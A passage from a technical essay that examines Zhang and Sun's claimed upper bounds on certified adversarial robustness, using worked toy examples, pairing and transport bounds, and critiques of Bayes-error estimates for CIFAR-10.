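Under this definition, accuracy and robustness don't conflict, even when labels are noisy. In the noisy-threshold example, the classifier that switches at 0 has a total score of 5% for every ε and every λ. At ε = 0, any classifier's total score is its ordinary error, so the objection about shrinking ε doesn't apply.

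Without the separate term for ordinary error, the test would check only whether predictions match the Bayes label. The same classifier would then score 100% at ε = 0, although one in twenty of its predictions differs from the sampled label.

Suggala and colleagues also studied the total when the sampled label of the centre replaces g and every neighbour counts. With λ = 1, this total is the failure rate under the standard definition, which is 5% + 4.75% = 9.75% for the classifier that switches at 0. They proved that only Bayes classifiers reach the lowest total if one of them satisfies a margin condition, meaning that its prediction almost never changes within ε of an input. If no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition, then for large enough λ the classifiers with the lowest total are less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

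The noisy-threshold example has no such margin, because inputs lie right up to the switch on both sides. With λ = 2, the classifier that switches at 0 has a total of 5% + 2 × 4.75% = 14.5%. The one that switches at 0.5 is less accurate, with an ordinary error of 7.25%, but its adversarial risk is 2.5%, so its total is lower, at 12.25%.

They tested the margin condition on artificial data with much heavier noise. The inputs fill two squares with sides of length 2, separated by a gap of 2. One of the two classes has 70% of the labels in the first square and 30% in the second, so the Bayes error is 30%. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples, measuring perturbations by the ℓ∞ distance. For ε up to 1, the classifiers had an ordinary error of 30%, the lowest possible. For larger ε, vicinities reach across the middle of the gap, and the error could rise above 30% when λ was large.

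Every input in this experiment is uncertain, so no classifier satisfies Formula 19 anywhere. Yet for ε up to 1, a Bayes classifier with its decision boundary in the middle of the gap scores 70% under the standard definition, the same as its ordinary accuracy. Under that definition, noise alone doesn't make robustness conflict with accuracy. The conflict arises when inputs with different Bayes labels lie close together.

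### What the tester would have to know

Both replacements need information that a test set doesn't contain. A tester who judges neighbours by the true rule has to learn the rule's value at inputs outside the data. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest membership queries, in which the tester picks an input and asks an authority for its label. If the vicinity is finite, the tester could in principle ask about every input in it. If inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many neighbours, so the tester can't query them all and needs further assumptions, such as a wide margin between the classes.

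Instead of using queries, Balcan and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to a chosen family. Their learner guarantees a prediction only where all the rules in that family that fit the training data agree. For example, suppose the true rule is a threshold, the labels are noise-free, the largest training input with label 0 is −0.1 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.2. Every threshold that fits lies between these two inputs, so the learner gives no guarantee there but can guarantee its predictions everywhere else, whether or not an attacker has moved the input. If the true rule is not a threshold, the guarantees may be false. In the example with two equal bits, a learner that allowed for both rules would withhold its guarantee on exactly the inputs that the attacker produces.

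Finding a neighbour's Bayes label requires knowing only which label is most probable there, not the whole posterior. In the noisy-threshold example, knowing that the switch is at 0 is enough, whether the noise is 5% or 30%. The most probable label is also easier to estimate than what Formula 19 requires, because a large sample can show that A is more probable than B, but no finite sample can show that the probability of B is exactly zero rather than one in a billion.

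Chowdhury and Urner propose that a classifier's prediction should stay the same around x out to the distance where the Bayes classifier's prediction changes. They note that a loss based on this requirement is hard to estimate from a sample because it depends on the Bayes classifier. Instead, they measure the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label and require a constant prediction within a fixed fraction of that distance, such as half.

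Label noise undermines this substitute. With 1,000 examples from the noisy-threshold distribution, about 50 have flipped labels, so a typical correctly labelled example has a flipped one about 0.2 away, and the required radius is about 0.1. With 100,000 examples, the radius is about 0.001. It shrinks toward zero as the data grow, even though the Bayes label changes only once in the whole range. Chowdhury and Urner's guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on data expanded in this way covers only noise-free labels.

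The remaining option is to use another classifier in place of the Bayes classifier. Suggala and colleagues suggest human vision or a large network pretrained on related data. A network can label any number of neighbours, but it may have its own adversarial examples, and the test would then treat its mistakes as correct. People are a more natural standard for photographs, but they are too slow to label more than a small sample of any vicinity.

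## The upper bound when the neighbours' labels are ignored

An upper bound on certified robust accuracy must hold for every possible classifier. Under the standard definition, a classifier passes at a centre x with label y if it predicts y at every neighbour of x. The irreducible robustness error is the lowest share of failures that any classifier can reach, and the upper bound is one minus this error. The bound depends only on where the labelled examples lie and on ε.

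Suppose classes A and B are equally common, A's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 6, B's are spread evenly between 5 and 11, and ε is 0.5. Between 5 and 6 the two labels are equally likely. One sixth of all inputs lie there, and any classifier mislabels half of them, so the Bayes error is 1/12, or about 8.3%. A classifier that predicts A below 5.5 and B above it achieves this error. But it fails the standard definition at every centre between 5 and 6, because each lies within 0.5 of the boundary at 5.5. Its failure rate is therefore 1/6, twice its ordinary error. An upper bound should show whether another classifier could do better.

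### Averaging over the vicinity

For a given classifier and centre, let s be the share of the vicinity where the classifier predicts the centre's label. The standard definition gives the classifier a credit of 1 if it predicts that label everywhere in the vicinity, and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score is the average credit over all centres. Since the credit is never larger than s, the score is never larger than the average of s.

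The average of s is also an ordinary accuracy, measured on altered data. Take each example, move its input to a random point in its vicinity, and keep its label. The result is the convolved distribution, D′. Its density for class k at an input x′ is the average of the original density over all inputs within ε of x′:

q(x′, k) = ∫ v(x′ − x) p(x, k) dx

Here p(x, k) is the original density of examples with input x and label k, and v is a function that is constant within distance ε, zero beyond it, and has a total of 1. A classifier's accuracy on D′ equals its average s, and no classifier's accuracy on D′ can exceed one minus the Bayes error of D′. So for every classifier,

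score under the standard definition ≤ accuracy on D′ ≤ 1 − β(D′)

This bound needs no assumption about the network or how anyone trained it.

Zhang and Sun prove in Theorem 2 that the Bayes error of D′ is at least as large as that of the original distribution D. The best accuracy on D is found by adding up the density of the densest class at each input, while for D′ each class's density is averaged before the densest class is chosen, which can't give a larger total. For example, if class A has densities 3 and 1 at two inputs and class B has densities 1 and 3, the average of the maxima is 3 but the maximum of the averages is 2. Moving an input at random can't make it easier to classify, because anyone who has the original input could move it at random themselves.

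They calculated the increase for two artificial datasets with two-number inputs and two classes, allowing each number to change by up to 0.15. Moons consists of two interlocking half-circles blurred by Gaussian noise, and its Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24%. Chan has a more irregular pattern, and its Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. The densities in Chan change sharply over short distances, and averaging changed which class was most probable in the central region. The upper bounds are therefore 90.76% for Moons and 90.34% for Chan.

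Zhang and Sun conclude from these figures that the Bayes error increases when developers use certified training. However, the calculation compares two distributions and involves no trained classifier, so it doesn't show whether training moves a classifier toward D′.

The bound is valid, but it can be very loose. In the overlap example, convolution makes A's density fall gradually from 5.5 to 6.5 and B's rise gradually from 4.5 to 5.5. The region where both are positive doubles in width, but the area under the lower curve is still 1/12, so the Bayes error doesn't change. The convolved distribution therefore gives an upper bound of 91.7%, the same as the best ordinary accuracy, while the classifier that switches at 5.5 scores only 83.3%.

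### Why robust training does not simply fit the convolved distribution

Theorem 1 makes the stronger claim that optimising for certified robustness "optimises classifiers towards" the convolved distribution instead of the original one. Zhang and Sun call the two goals equivalent on their project page.

The proof starts from the average of ⌊s⌋, which a robust classifier should maximise. The floor function rounds down to a whole number, so s = 1 stays 1 but s = 0.999 becomes 0. This average matches the standard definition, except that it ignores failures that fill no volume, such as a single misclassified point. The proof then uses the fact that the expression inside the floor has the form of a convolution to conclude that the classifier's target is D′.

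Without the floor function, the conclusion would follow. The average of s would then be a sum of contributions, one for each moved input x′, that each depend only on the prediction at x′, so the best policy would be to predict the densest class of D′ at every input. With the floor function, the contributions are no longer separate, because a wrong prediction at one neighbour cancels the credit for all the others.

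Accuracy on D′ and certified robust accuracy can even rank classifiers in opposite orders. In the strip example, where the label is 1 only between −0.5 and 0.5, the true rule is also the Bayes classifier of D′. Its accuracy is 97.5% on D′ but 90% under the standard definition, while the always-0 classifier has 95% on both. At the centre 0.8, which has the label 0, the true rule predicts 0 for four fifths of the neighbours, so this centre counts as 0.8 on D′ but as zero under the standard definition.

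Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) describe the general obstacle in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. An ordinary Bayes classifier makes the best prediction at each input separately. The best robust classifier can't be found this way, because the failure rate under attack depends on predictions throughout a ball around each centre. They proved that a best robust classifier nevertheless exists for two classes and the usual distances. They also proved that, for at least one such classifier, every input lies in a ball of radius ε, not necessarily centred on that input, where the prediction is constant. A class region thinner than 2ε can't contain such a ball, so a classifier can drop the region without lowering its score. The effect is stronger in the strip example, where dropping a region exactly 2ε wide raises the score.

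There are cases in which blurring the data does lead to the best robust classifier. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the exact solution for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, when an attacker can move an input by a straight-line distance ε smaller than the length of μ. The best robust classifier adds up the coordinates with the weights

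w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, where τ satisfies τ‖w‖ = ε

and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Here I is the identity matrix. These are the weights of the ordinary Bayes classifier after someone has added Gaussian noise of variance τ to every coordinate. For example, suppose the first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the second coordinate gets ten times the weight of the first. If ε is about 0.51, τ is 1, and the first coordinate gets about five times the weight of the second.

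The intuition behind Theorem 1 is therefore sound, at least for these distributions, but the required noise is not the noise in D′. Moving inputs uniformly within a disc of radius 0.51 adds a variance of only about 0.065 to each coordinate, roughly a fifteenth of τ. Random movement is usually less damaging than an attack, because an attacker always picks the most damaging direction.

### Pairing examples that share a neighbour

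An exact limit can be found without convolution. No classifier can pass at both of two differently labelled examples that share a neighbour, which for ordinary distances means examples at most 2ε apart. A tester can therefore pair off such examples, using each once, and count at least one failure per pair.

In the overlap example, we can pair each A input between 4 and 6 with the B input exactly 1 unit, or 2ε, above it. The A inputs in these pairs make up one sixth of all examples, and the B inputs make up another sixth, so every classifier fails at no less than one sixth of the inputs. The classifier that switches at 5.5 fails at exactly one sixth, so the limit is 83.3%.

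Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the best possible pairing always gives the exact limit when there are two equally common classes. They describe the pairing as a transport problem, in which one has to match all of class A with all of class B as cheaply as possible. Matching two examples costs 0 if they share a neighbour and 1 otherwise. If the lowest average cost is C, the lowest failure rate is

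(1 − C) / 2

In the overlap example, one third of A can be paired at zero cost, so C = 2/3 and the failure rate is 1/6.

For a finite dataset, the result is essentially an older theorem about matchings by Kőnig and Egerváry. The smallest number of examples that a classifier must fail on equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no examples. Suppose ε is 0.5 and there are five examples: three from A at 1, 2 and 3, and two from B at 1.8 and 5. The B example at 1.8 conflicts with the A examples at 1 and 2 because it is within 1 unit of each, and there are no other conflicts. Both conflicts involve the example at 1.8, so only one such pair can be chosen, and every classifier fails on at least one example. A classifier can label the other four vicinities correctly if it gives up the one at 1.8.

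Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance. The attacker does best by shifting every example of each class by the same amount toward the other class. With one-dimensional inputs and means two standard deviations on either side of zero, the Bayes error is 2.3%. If ε is half a standard deviation, the exact failure rate is 6.7%, but the Bayes error of the convolved distribution is only 2.7%, which is about a tenth of the real increase. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same transport methods to derive further limits from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

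With three or more classes, pairs aren't enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, consider every group of differently labelled examples that have a neighbour in common. For each example i, let pᵢ be its probability and let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier, which may choose its predictions at random, is right at the worst neighbour of i. The upper bound is the largest value of

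Σ pᵢ qᵢ, with every qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 within each such group

The second condition holds because the probabilities of different predictions at the shared neighbour can't add up to more than 1.

Suppose there are three equally likely examples from three classes. If all three vicinities share a neighbour, the bound is 1/3. If each pair of vicinities overlaps but the three have no common point, each qᵢ can be 1/2, and the bound is 1/2. In the second case, a classifier that always gives the same prediction for the same input, as ordinary networks do, can still get only one of the three right. The multi-class bound is therefore valid for ordinary networks, but they sometimes cannot achieve it.

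Ten classes of 5,000 examples each give about 10³⁷ possible groups, which is too many to check, so Dai and colleagues check only small groups, such as pairs and triples. Leaving out the conditions for larger groups can only raise the result, so it is still a valid upper bound. They found that it was close to the exact limit for the perturbation sizes researchers normally use.

Both groups applied their methods to image datasets and compared the limits with the accuracy of classifiers trained on attacked images. Bhagoji and colleagues found that these classifiers fell further below the limit as ε grew, and that the shortfall was especially large on CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, Dai and colleagues found a much larger shortfall. So conflicts between the labelled images explain only part of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose.

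Dataset size may explain another part of the shortfall. A small sample contains few close pairs, even if a larger sample from the same distribution would contain many. On average, the limit for a sample is at least as high as the limit for the whole distribution. But researchers measure certified robust accuracy on a finite test set, and the pairing bound for that test set directly limits the reported score.

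### Equation 27

Zhang and Sun use another formula for their main results. They introduce it as the irreducible robustness error when robustness means the standard definition alone. In the preprint of their paper, Equation 27 reads

ζ = ∫ over K† of q(x) dx + ∫ outside K† of [ 1 − max over k of q(k | x) ] q(x) dx

where q(x) is the density of D′ at x and q(k | x) is the posterior there. To find the region K†, one first assigns each input entirely to its most probable label under D′, which Zhang and Sun call hardening the distribution. One then convolves the hardened distribution with the vicinity a second time. K† consists of the inputs that end up with more than one possible label, which are those less than ε from a place where the most probable label changes.

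The first term counts every input in K† as a failure, because these inputs are too close to a boundary for their predictions to be stable. The second term covers the remaining inputs. Their predictions are stable, so they fail only when the label differs from the most probable one.

In the overlap example, the most probable label under D′ changes at 5.5. K† runs from 5 to 6 and contains 14.6% of D′. Outside K†, labels that differ from the most probable one make up another 2.1%. The total is 16.7%, or 1/6, which matches the exact limit from pairing.

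In the strip example, the most probable label under D′ changes at −0.5 and 0.5, so K† covers the inputs between −1 and 1. These inputs make up 10% of D′ and the second term is zero, so Equation 27 gives an upper bound of 90%. The always-0 classifier scores 95% under the standard definition, so the bound is wrong. The exact limit is 95%, because each input in the strip can be paired with a different input half a unit away, outside the strip.

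The error has two causes. First, Equation 27 gives the failure rate of one classifier, the Bayes classifier of D′. If another classifier is more robust, the formula overstates the lowest possible failure rate. In the strip example, the Bayes classifier of D′ is the true rule, which is less robust than the always-0 classifier.

The second cause is that the formula takes its centres from D′, where the inputs have already moved by up to ε, and then lets an attacker move them again. Suppose class A lies between 0 and 5 and class B between 6.2 and 11.2, with equal frequency and ε = 0.5. A classifier that switches at 5.6 is robust at every original input. But D′ extends A up to 5.5 and B down to 5.7, and 0.9% of its inputs fall in K†. Equation 27 therefore gives an upper bound of 99.1%, even though 100% is possible. These false failures disappear only when the gap between the classes reaches 3ε,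 although a gap just above 2ε is enough for perfect robustness.

The table compares the three calculations. Zhang and Sun don't work through any of these examples.

| Example | 1 − Bayes error of D′ | Equation 27 | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Strip | 97.5% | 90% | 95% |
| Classes 1.2 units apart | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

The same problem seems to occur in Chan, one of Zhang and Sun's datasets. A constant classifier passes at every centre that has the label it predicts, so the true limit is never lower than the share of the most common class. Each class makes up half of Chan, so the limit there is at least 50%. Zhang and Sun report a certified robust accuracy of 32.35% on Chan and state that their bound exceeded the certified accuracy by 1.5 to 7.1 points across their four datasets. That puts their bound for Chan below 40%, at least ten points lower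 than the constant classifier's score.

This could be fixed by taking the centres from D. The formula would then give the score of an actual classifier, and the true limit would be at least that high. One minus the Bayes error of D′ would still be an upper bound, so the limit would lie between the two figures, though the range could be wide.

### The measured bounds for Moons and CIFAR-10

Moons is the most reliable of the four experiments because its density has a known formula. Zhang and Sun trained a small network in the usual way, and it reached an ordinary accuracy of 91.23%, close to the maximum of 91.46%, and a certified robust accuracy of about 80%. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy to 89.66% but raised certified robust accuracy to 84.24%, just below the upper bound of 85.72% from Equation 27.

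They regard the small gap of 1.5 points as evidence that little improvement is possible on Moons. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Equation 27, which gives the failure rate of one sensible classifier on slightly blurred data. A well-trained network should score about as well as that classifier whether or not a better one exists. The figures do show that the limit for Moons is between about 84.2%, which the network reached, and 90.76%, the bound from the Bayes error of D′.

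For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculated a bound of 67.49% with ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two brightness steps. They compare this with the best certified results in the literature, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The network they trained themselves reached 60.12%. The project page describes 67.49% as a "theoretical ceiling" that certified training is approaching.

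The comparison is a weak test because published results would fall below 67.49% if that were the true limit, but also if the true limit were 90% and the training methods were poor. Equation 27 can also give a figure that is too low, so 67.49% is not guaranteed to be an upper bound even if the estimated densities are perfect.

By the pairing argument, a classifier could pass at all test images that share no neighbour with an image of another class. If 67.49% were a real ceiling, every classifier would fail on at least 32.51% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At least 3,251 of them would then need a counterpart from another class that looks almost the same, differing by no more than four brightness steps in each of the 3,072 colour values.

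Zhang and Sun mention the objection that the classes in real datasets are well separated. They reply that photography and compression lose information, so some Bayes error is inevitable, and cite the relabelled CIFAR-10 images as evidence. This is a reasonable argument that the limit for all possible photographs is below 100%. It doesn't show that the limit is near 67%, and it doesn't imply a limit on scores for a test set in which each image has only one label.

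A classifier whose certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 exceeded 67.49% by more than about one point would refute the ceiling. Its certificates could cover 2/255 or a larger distance such as 8/255, because a larger vicinity contains the smaller one, so the true limit can't rise as ε grows. The one-point margin allows for chance variation, which has a standard error of roughly half a point in a test set of 10,000 images.

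Accuracy under attack is weaker evidence against the 67.49% ceiling. If a classifier withstood known attacks on 75% of the images at 8/255, its true robust accuracy could still be below the ceiling, but only if the attacks had missed adversarial examples for at least about 7.5% of the images. The ceiling would become hard to defend if several stronger, independent attacks also failed to find them.

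### Estimating densities and Bayes errors for images

There is no known formula for the density of real images, such as photographs of cats. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation for Chan, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (a dataset of small clothing pictures). This method places a smooth bump on each example and adds up the bumps of each class. Wider bumps make the density smoother and increase the overlap between classes.

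When each image occurs only once, with one label, all the overlap in the estimated density comes from the bumps. Adding bumps is a convolution, so the estimate of the original distribution has already gone through the kind of blurring that turns D into D′. If the bumps are much wider than the vicinity, their width affects the calculated bound more than ε does.

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested how well such methods recover a known Bayes error. They generated two-class data from clusters and spheres and ran 2,500 simulations per scenario. Their goal was a 95% confidence range narrower than five percentage points. The most accurate method overall used nearest neighbours, not kernel densities. To reach the goal, it needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 when each input had only four numbers. Some other methods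 did better than nearest neighbours as the inputs grew, but none of those reached the goal. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class and 3,072 numbers per image.

These simulations make it hard to believe that a density estimate could determine the CIFAR-10 bound to two decimal places. They don't measure the error in Zhang and Sun's estimate, though, because photographs have far more structure than an arbitrary cloud of points in 3,072 dimensions.

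Zhang and Sun report ordinary Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for the image datasets FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a different method for these, developed by Ishida and colleagues, that doesn't require a density. Several people label the same image, and the shares of their votes are treated as the posterior. The Bayes error is then the average minority share over all images. If 45 out of 50 people choose one of two labels, the minority share for that image is 10%.

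*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that soft labels can give too high an estimate of the Bayes error. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per image, the estimate was higher than an existing network's test error of 0.05%. The true Bayes error can't be higher than a real classifier's error, apart from chance variation in the test set.

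Ushio and colleagues point to how people labelled the images as the reason for the discrepancy. The creators of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for pictures of each class and shrank them afterwards, so the test labels come from the full-size pictures. The later volunteers saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise, so their votes describe a more uncertain labelling process than the one that produced the test labels. The limited number of votes can't explain the discrepancy, because Ushio and colleagues proved that it makes the estimate too low on average, in this case by less than 0.3 percentage points.

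This also weakens one of Zhang and Sun's comparisons. They observe that the irreducible robustness error of the two image datasets, between 25.0% and 32.7%, is at least six times the Bayes error, and they suggest that certified training probably creates the additional uncertainty. But the Bayes errors come from human votes and the robustness errors from kernel densities, so some of the difference could be due to the methods. A fairer comparison would calculate both from the same estimated density, with ε = 0 for the Bayes error and ε = 2/255 for the robustness error.

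Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, argue that one generally cannot calculate a Bayes error from a single dataset, because it is a property of the distribution that produced the data. They propose choosing how much noise a dataset's inputs and labels may contain, then calculating limits on accuracy from the dataset. These limits apply to an enlarged dataset, which adds the labels that the chosen noise would allow. They tried the method on datasets including CIFAR-10, and they call comparisons with classifiers tested on the original images descriptive only.

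The pairing bound can be computed from only the labelled images, the distance and ε, without a density or an estimate of label noise. To check the claimed ceiling of 67.49% on a test set, a tester could start by searching for differently labelled images within 4/255 of each other.

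## The upper bound when every neighbour must be correct

The limits in the previous section depend only on the labels of the centres. Under the neighbour-correct definition, every classifier also fails at a centre whose vicinity contains two possible labels, so finding the upper bound mostly means counting such vicinities.

Zhang and Sun first count the centres that are themselves uncertain, then add the centres near an uncertain input, and finally give a formula based on the convolved distribution. The overlap example shows what each stage adds. Its two equally common classes share the inputs between 5 and 6, ε is 0.5, and the Bayes error is 8.3%.

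### Centres with an uncertain label

Let ζ♯ be the irreducible robustness error under the neighbour-correct definition. Theorem 3 gives it a lower limit:

ζ♯ ≥ ∫ ⌈1 − max over k of p(k | x)⌉ p(x) dx ≥ β

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, so the expression inside the integral equals 1 for every uncertain input and 0 for every certain one. The integral is therefore the probability that an input is uncertain.

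The proof applies Formula 19 to the centre, x. Since x is one of its own neighbours, and a single prediction can't match two possible labels, no classifier can meet the requirement when the label of x is uncertain.

The integral is at least as large as the Bayes error β because it counts each uncertain input as a full error, while the best classifier is still right some of the time at such an input. In the overlap example, one sixth of the inputs are uncertain. Theorem 3 therefore gives an irreducible error of at least 16.7%, which is twice the Bayes error, and an upper bound of 83.3%.

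Corollary 1 is for cases where someone knows the Bayes error but not the posteriors. With K classes, the most probable label at any input has a probability of at least 1/K, so the best classifier is wrong at an uncertain input at most 1 − 1/K of the time. Hence β is at most (1 − 1/K) times the probability of an uncertain input, and rearranging gives

ζ♯ ≥ K / (K − 1) × β

The irreducible error is at least twice the Bayes error with two classes, and at least 10/9 times the Bayes error with ten. Corollary 1 gives the same figure as Theorem 3 only if all K labels are equally likely at every uncertain input. This is true in the overlap example, where both give 16.7%. In the noisy-threshold example, where every label has a 5% chance of being flipped, Corollary 1 gives 10% and Theorem 3 gives 100%.

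For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error of 5.2%. Corollary 1 then gives an irreducible error of at least 5.8%, which would still allow a score of 94.2%. More generally, the corollary implies that if the Bayes error is above zero, the irreducible error under this definition is strictly larger than the Bayes error, however small the perturbations.

### Centres near an uncertain input

In the overlap example, the input 4.8 certainly belongs to class A. But its vicinity runs from 4.3 to 5.3, and the inputs from 5 to 5.3 could have either label. No prediction is right for all of them, so every classifier fails at 4.8 too.

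The failing centres therefore run from 4.5 to 6.5, a distance ε beyond the uncertain region on each side. The two added stretches together contain 8.3% of the inputs, which raises the irreducible error to 25% and lowers the upper bound to 75%. This bound is exact, because the classifier that switches at 5.5 passes at every input outside that range.

Corollary 2 is a way to estimate the added margin from the size of the uncertain region, without knowing its shape:

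ζ♯ ≥ 2 × ε × p_min × V^((d − 1)/d) + P(uncertain)

V is the volume of the uncertain region, d is the number of values in an input, and p_min is the lowest density anywhere in the input space. If the vicinity isn't a ball, ε is the radius of a ball with the same volume. In the overlap example, d is 1, so the factor containing V equals 1. The lowest density is 1/12, so the margin term is 2 × 0.5 × 1/12, or 8.3%. The total is again 25%.

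The derivation uses the fact that, of all regions with a given volume, a ball has the smallest margin around it. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of 10, the uncertain region is a disc of radius 1 in the middle, and ε is 0.5. The disc contains 3.1% of the inputs and its margin, the ring around it, contains 3.9%, so the true failure rate is 7.1%. Zhang and Sun's proof replaces the area of the ring with the circumference of the disc times ε, which reduces the margin to 3.1%. It then replaces a constant that depends on the dimension, 3.54 for two dimensions, with 2, which reduces the margin to 1.8% and the total to 4.9%.

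The constant is exactly 2 for an input with one value, so using 2 discards none of the margin term. But the constant grows to about 229 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and using 2 then discards more than 99% of the term.

The dependence on p_min is a more serious limitation, because the margin term disappears if the density is zero anywhere in the input space, however far from the uncertain region. If the input space in the overlap example were all real numbers instead of 0 to 11, p_min would be zero because no inputs occur below 0. Corollary 2 would then give only 16.7%, although the data and the failing centres would be the same. In any unbounded space p_min has to be zero, since a density that stayed above some positive number would have an infinite total. It is presumably also zero for photographs, because most patterns of pixels never occur. Zhang and Sun do recommend the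 corollary mainly for cases where p_min is known and isn't zero.

Restricting the input space to make p_min positive can cause the opposite problem. In the noisy-threshold example, every input from −10 to 10 is uncertain and p_min is 1/20. Corollary 2 then gives an irreducible error of 100% + 5% = 105%, which is impossible. The extra 5% comes from a margin below −10 and above 10, where there are no inputs. The corollary therefore needs the unstated condition that the whole margin lies inside the space over which p_min is measured.

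Someone who knows where the uncertain region is can avoid both problems by directly calculating the share of inputs within ε of it. This share is always a lower bound on the irreducible error, and it doesn't involve p_min.

### Reading the bound from the convolved distribution

Zhang and Sun's last formula for this definition, Equation 26, uses the convolved distribution D′, in which each input has moved at random within its vicinity and kept its label:

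ζ♯ = average over D′ of [ 1 − ⌊max over k of q(k | x)⌋ ]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down, so the expression is 0 where D′ has a single possible label and 1 everywhere else. The average is the share of D′ that is uncertain. (The accompanying text describes it as the share with a deterministic label, which is the reverse of what the formula calculates.)

In the overlap example, convolution extends class A up to 6.5 and class B down to 4.5. Both labels are possible between 4.5 and 6.5, and 25% of D′ lies there, so Equation 26 matches the direct count.

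The agreement arises because a label is possible at a point in D′ if examples with that label occur in the point's vicinity. A point is therefore uncertain under D′ when its vicinity contains more than one possible label. This includes cases where every label in the vicinity is certain but the labels differ. Theorem 3 and its corollaries miss these cases. In the strip example, where the label is 1 only between −0.5 and 0.5, no original input is uncertain. Theorem 3 and Corollary 1 therefore give an irreducible error of at least zero, and Corollary 2 has no uncertain region to put a margin around. Equation 26 covers the inputs between −1 and 1 and correctly gives 10%.

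So Equation 26 identifies the right region but measures its share of D′ instead of its share of the original inputs. As with Equation 27, the formula for the standard definition, this can make the bound wrong. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class A and lie evenly between 0 and 5, the other 10% belong to class B and lie evenly between 5.5 and 10.5, and ε is 0.5. Convolution extends A up to 5.5 and B down to 5, and 2.5% of D′ lies in the overlap, so Equation 26 gives an upper bound of 97.5%. But a classifier that switches from A to B at 5.5 passes at every A input and fails only at the B inputs between 5.5 and 6, which are 1% of the total. It therefore scores 99% under the neighbour-correct definition, which exceeds the bound.

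Counting the original inputs in the same region repairs the formula. In this example no original input lies between 5 and 5.5, so the repaired upper bound is 100%. This bound is valid but 1 percentage point too high, because it misses the conflict between A and B inputs that share a neighbour in the gap, where no labelled examples occur. Formula 19 has no effect in the gap, but Formula 2 still requires the shared neighbour to have both labels, and the pairing method from the previous section counts this conflict.

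The irreducible error grows with ε because a larger vicinity contains every label that the smaller one did, so a centre that fails at one ε also fails at any larger one. Zhang and Sun reach the same conclusion from Equation 26 by arguing that the Bayes error of D′ grows with ε, but it doesn't always. In the overlap example, it stays at 8.3% as ε rises from 0 to 0.5, while the uncertain share of D′ rises from 16.7% to 25%.

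### Two causes of the lower limit

In the overlap example, the limit drops from 83.3% under the standard definition to 75% under the neighbour-correct definition. Such a drop could occur either because some neighbours have uncertain labels or because a true boundary runs through the vicinity, so that neighbours on either side have different labels that are both certain.

Zhang and Sun name two sources of irreducible error: examples whose own labels are uncertain, and examples whose neighbours have uncertain labels. They don't list boundaries between classes where the labels are certain, although Equation 26 also includes the error these cause.

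Requiring a neighbour's prediction to match only the Bayes label (the most probable label at that neighbour), rather than every possible label, separates the two causes of the drop. The drop should disappear if it is due to minority labels and remain if it is due to a true boundary. The table applies this test to three examples. In the "faint strip", a variation on the strip example, inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 have the label 1 only 10% of the time, and all other inputs have the label 0.

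| Highest possible score | Overlap | Strip | Faint strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 91.7% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Standard definition | 83.3% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Standard, plus the Bayes label at every neighbour | 83.3% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Neighbour-correct definition | 75% | 90% | 90% |

In the overlap example, the whole drop from 83.3% to 75% comes from uncertain labels. Both labels are equally probable between 5 and 6, so the Bayes label in the table is A up to 5.5 and B above it. Making ε smaller doesn't narrow the gap. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 90% under the standard definition and 81.7% under the neighbour-correct one, which is still a difference of 8.3 points.

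The strip example has no uncertain labels, so its drop from 95% to 90% comes entirely from the boundaries. The always-0 classifier no longer passes at the centres just outside the strip.

Requiring correct neighbours doesn't always lower the limit. In the strip example, the limit at ε = 0.1 is 98% under both definitions. Centres near the boundary already count against a classifier under the standard definition, because its prediction has to change somewhere. The requirement lowers the limit only if a classifier could do better under the standard definition by ignoring the strip, which happens only when the strip is narrower than 4ε. For two large regions that meet at a single boundary, with certain labels and evenly spread inputs, the two definitions have the same limit.

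In the strip example, the lower limit excludes a classifier that mislabels a whole class, which is a good reason for a stricter definition. The lower limit is harder to justify in the faint strip, where predicting 0 everywhere is optimal by any ordinary standard but still fails the neighbour-correct definition at 10% of centres. Lowering the minority probability from 10% to one in a million would raise the best ordinary accuracy to 99.999995%, but the neighbour-correct limit would stay at 90%.

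### When the bound falls to zero

If both labels are possible at every input, every input is uncertain and the upper bound is zero. The noisy-threshold example has this property by construction, but so do any two classes with Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian density becomes extremely small far from its mean but never reaches zero.

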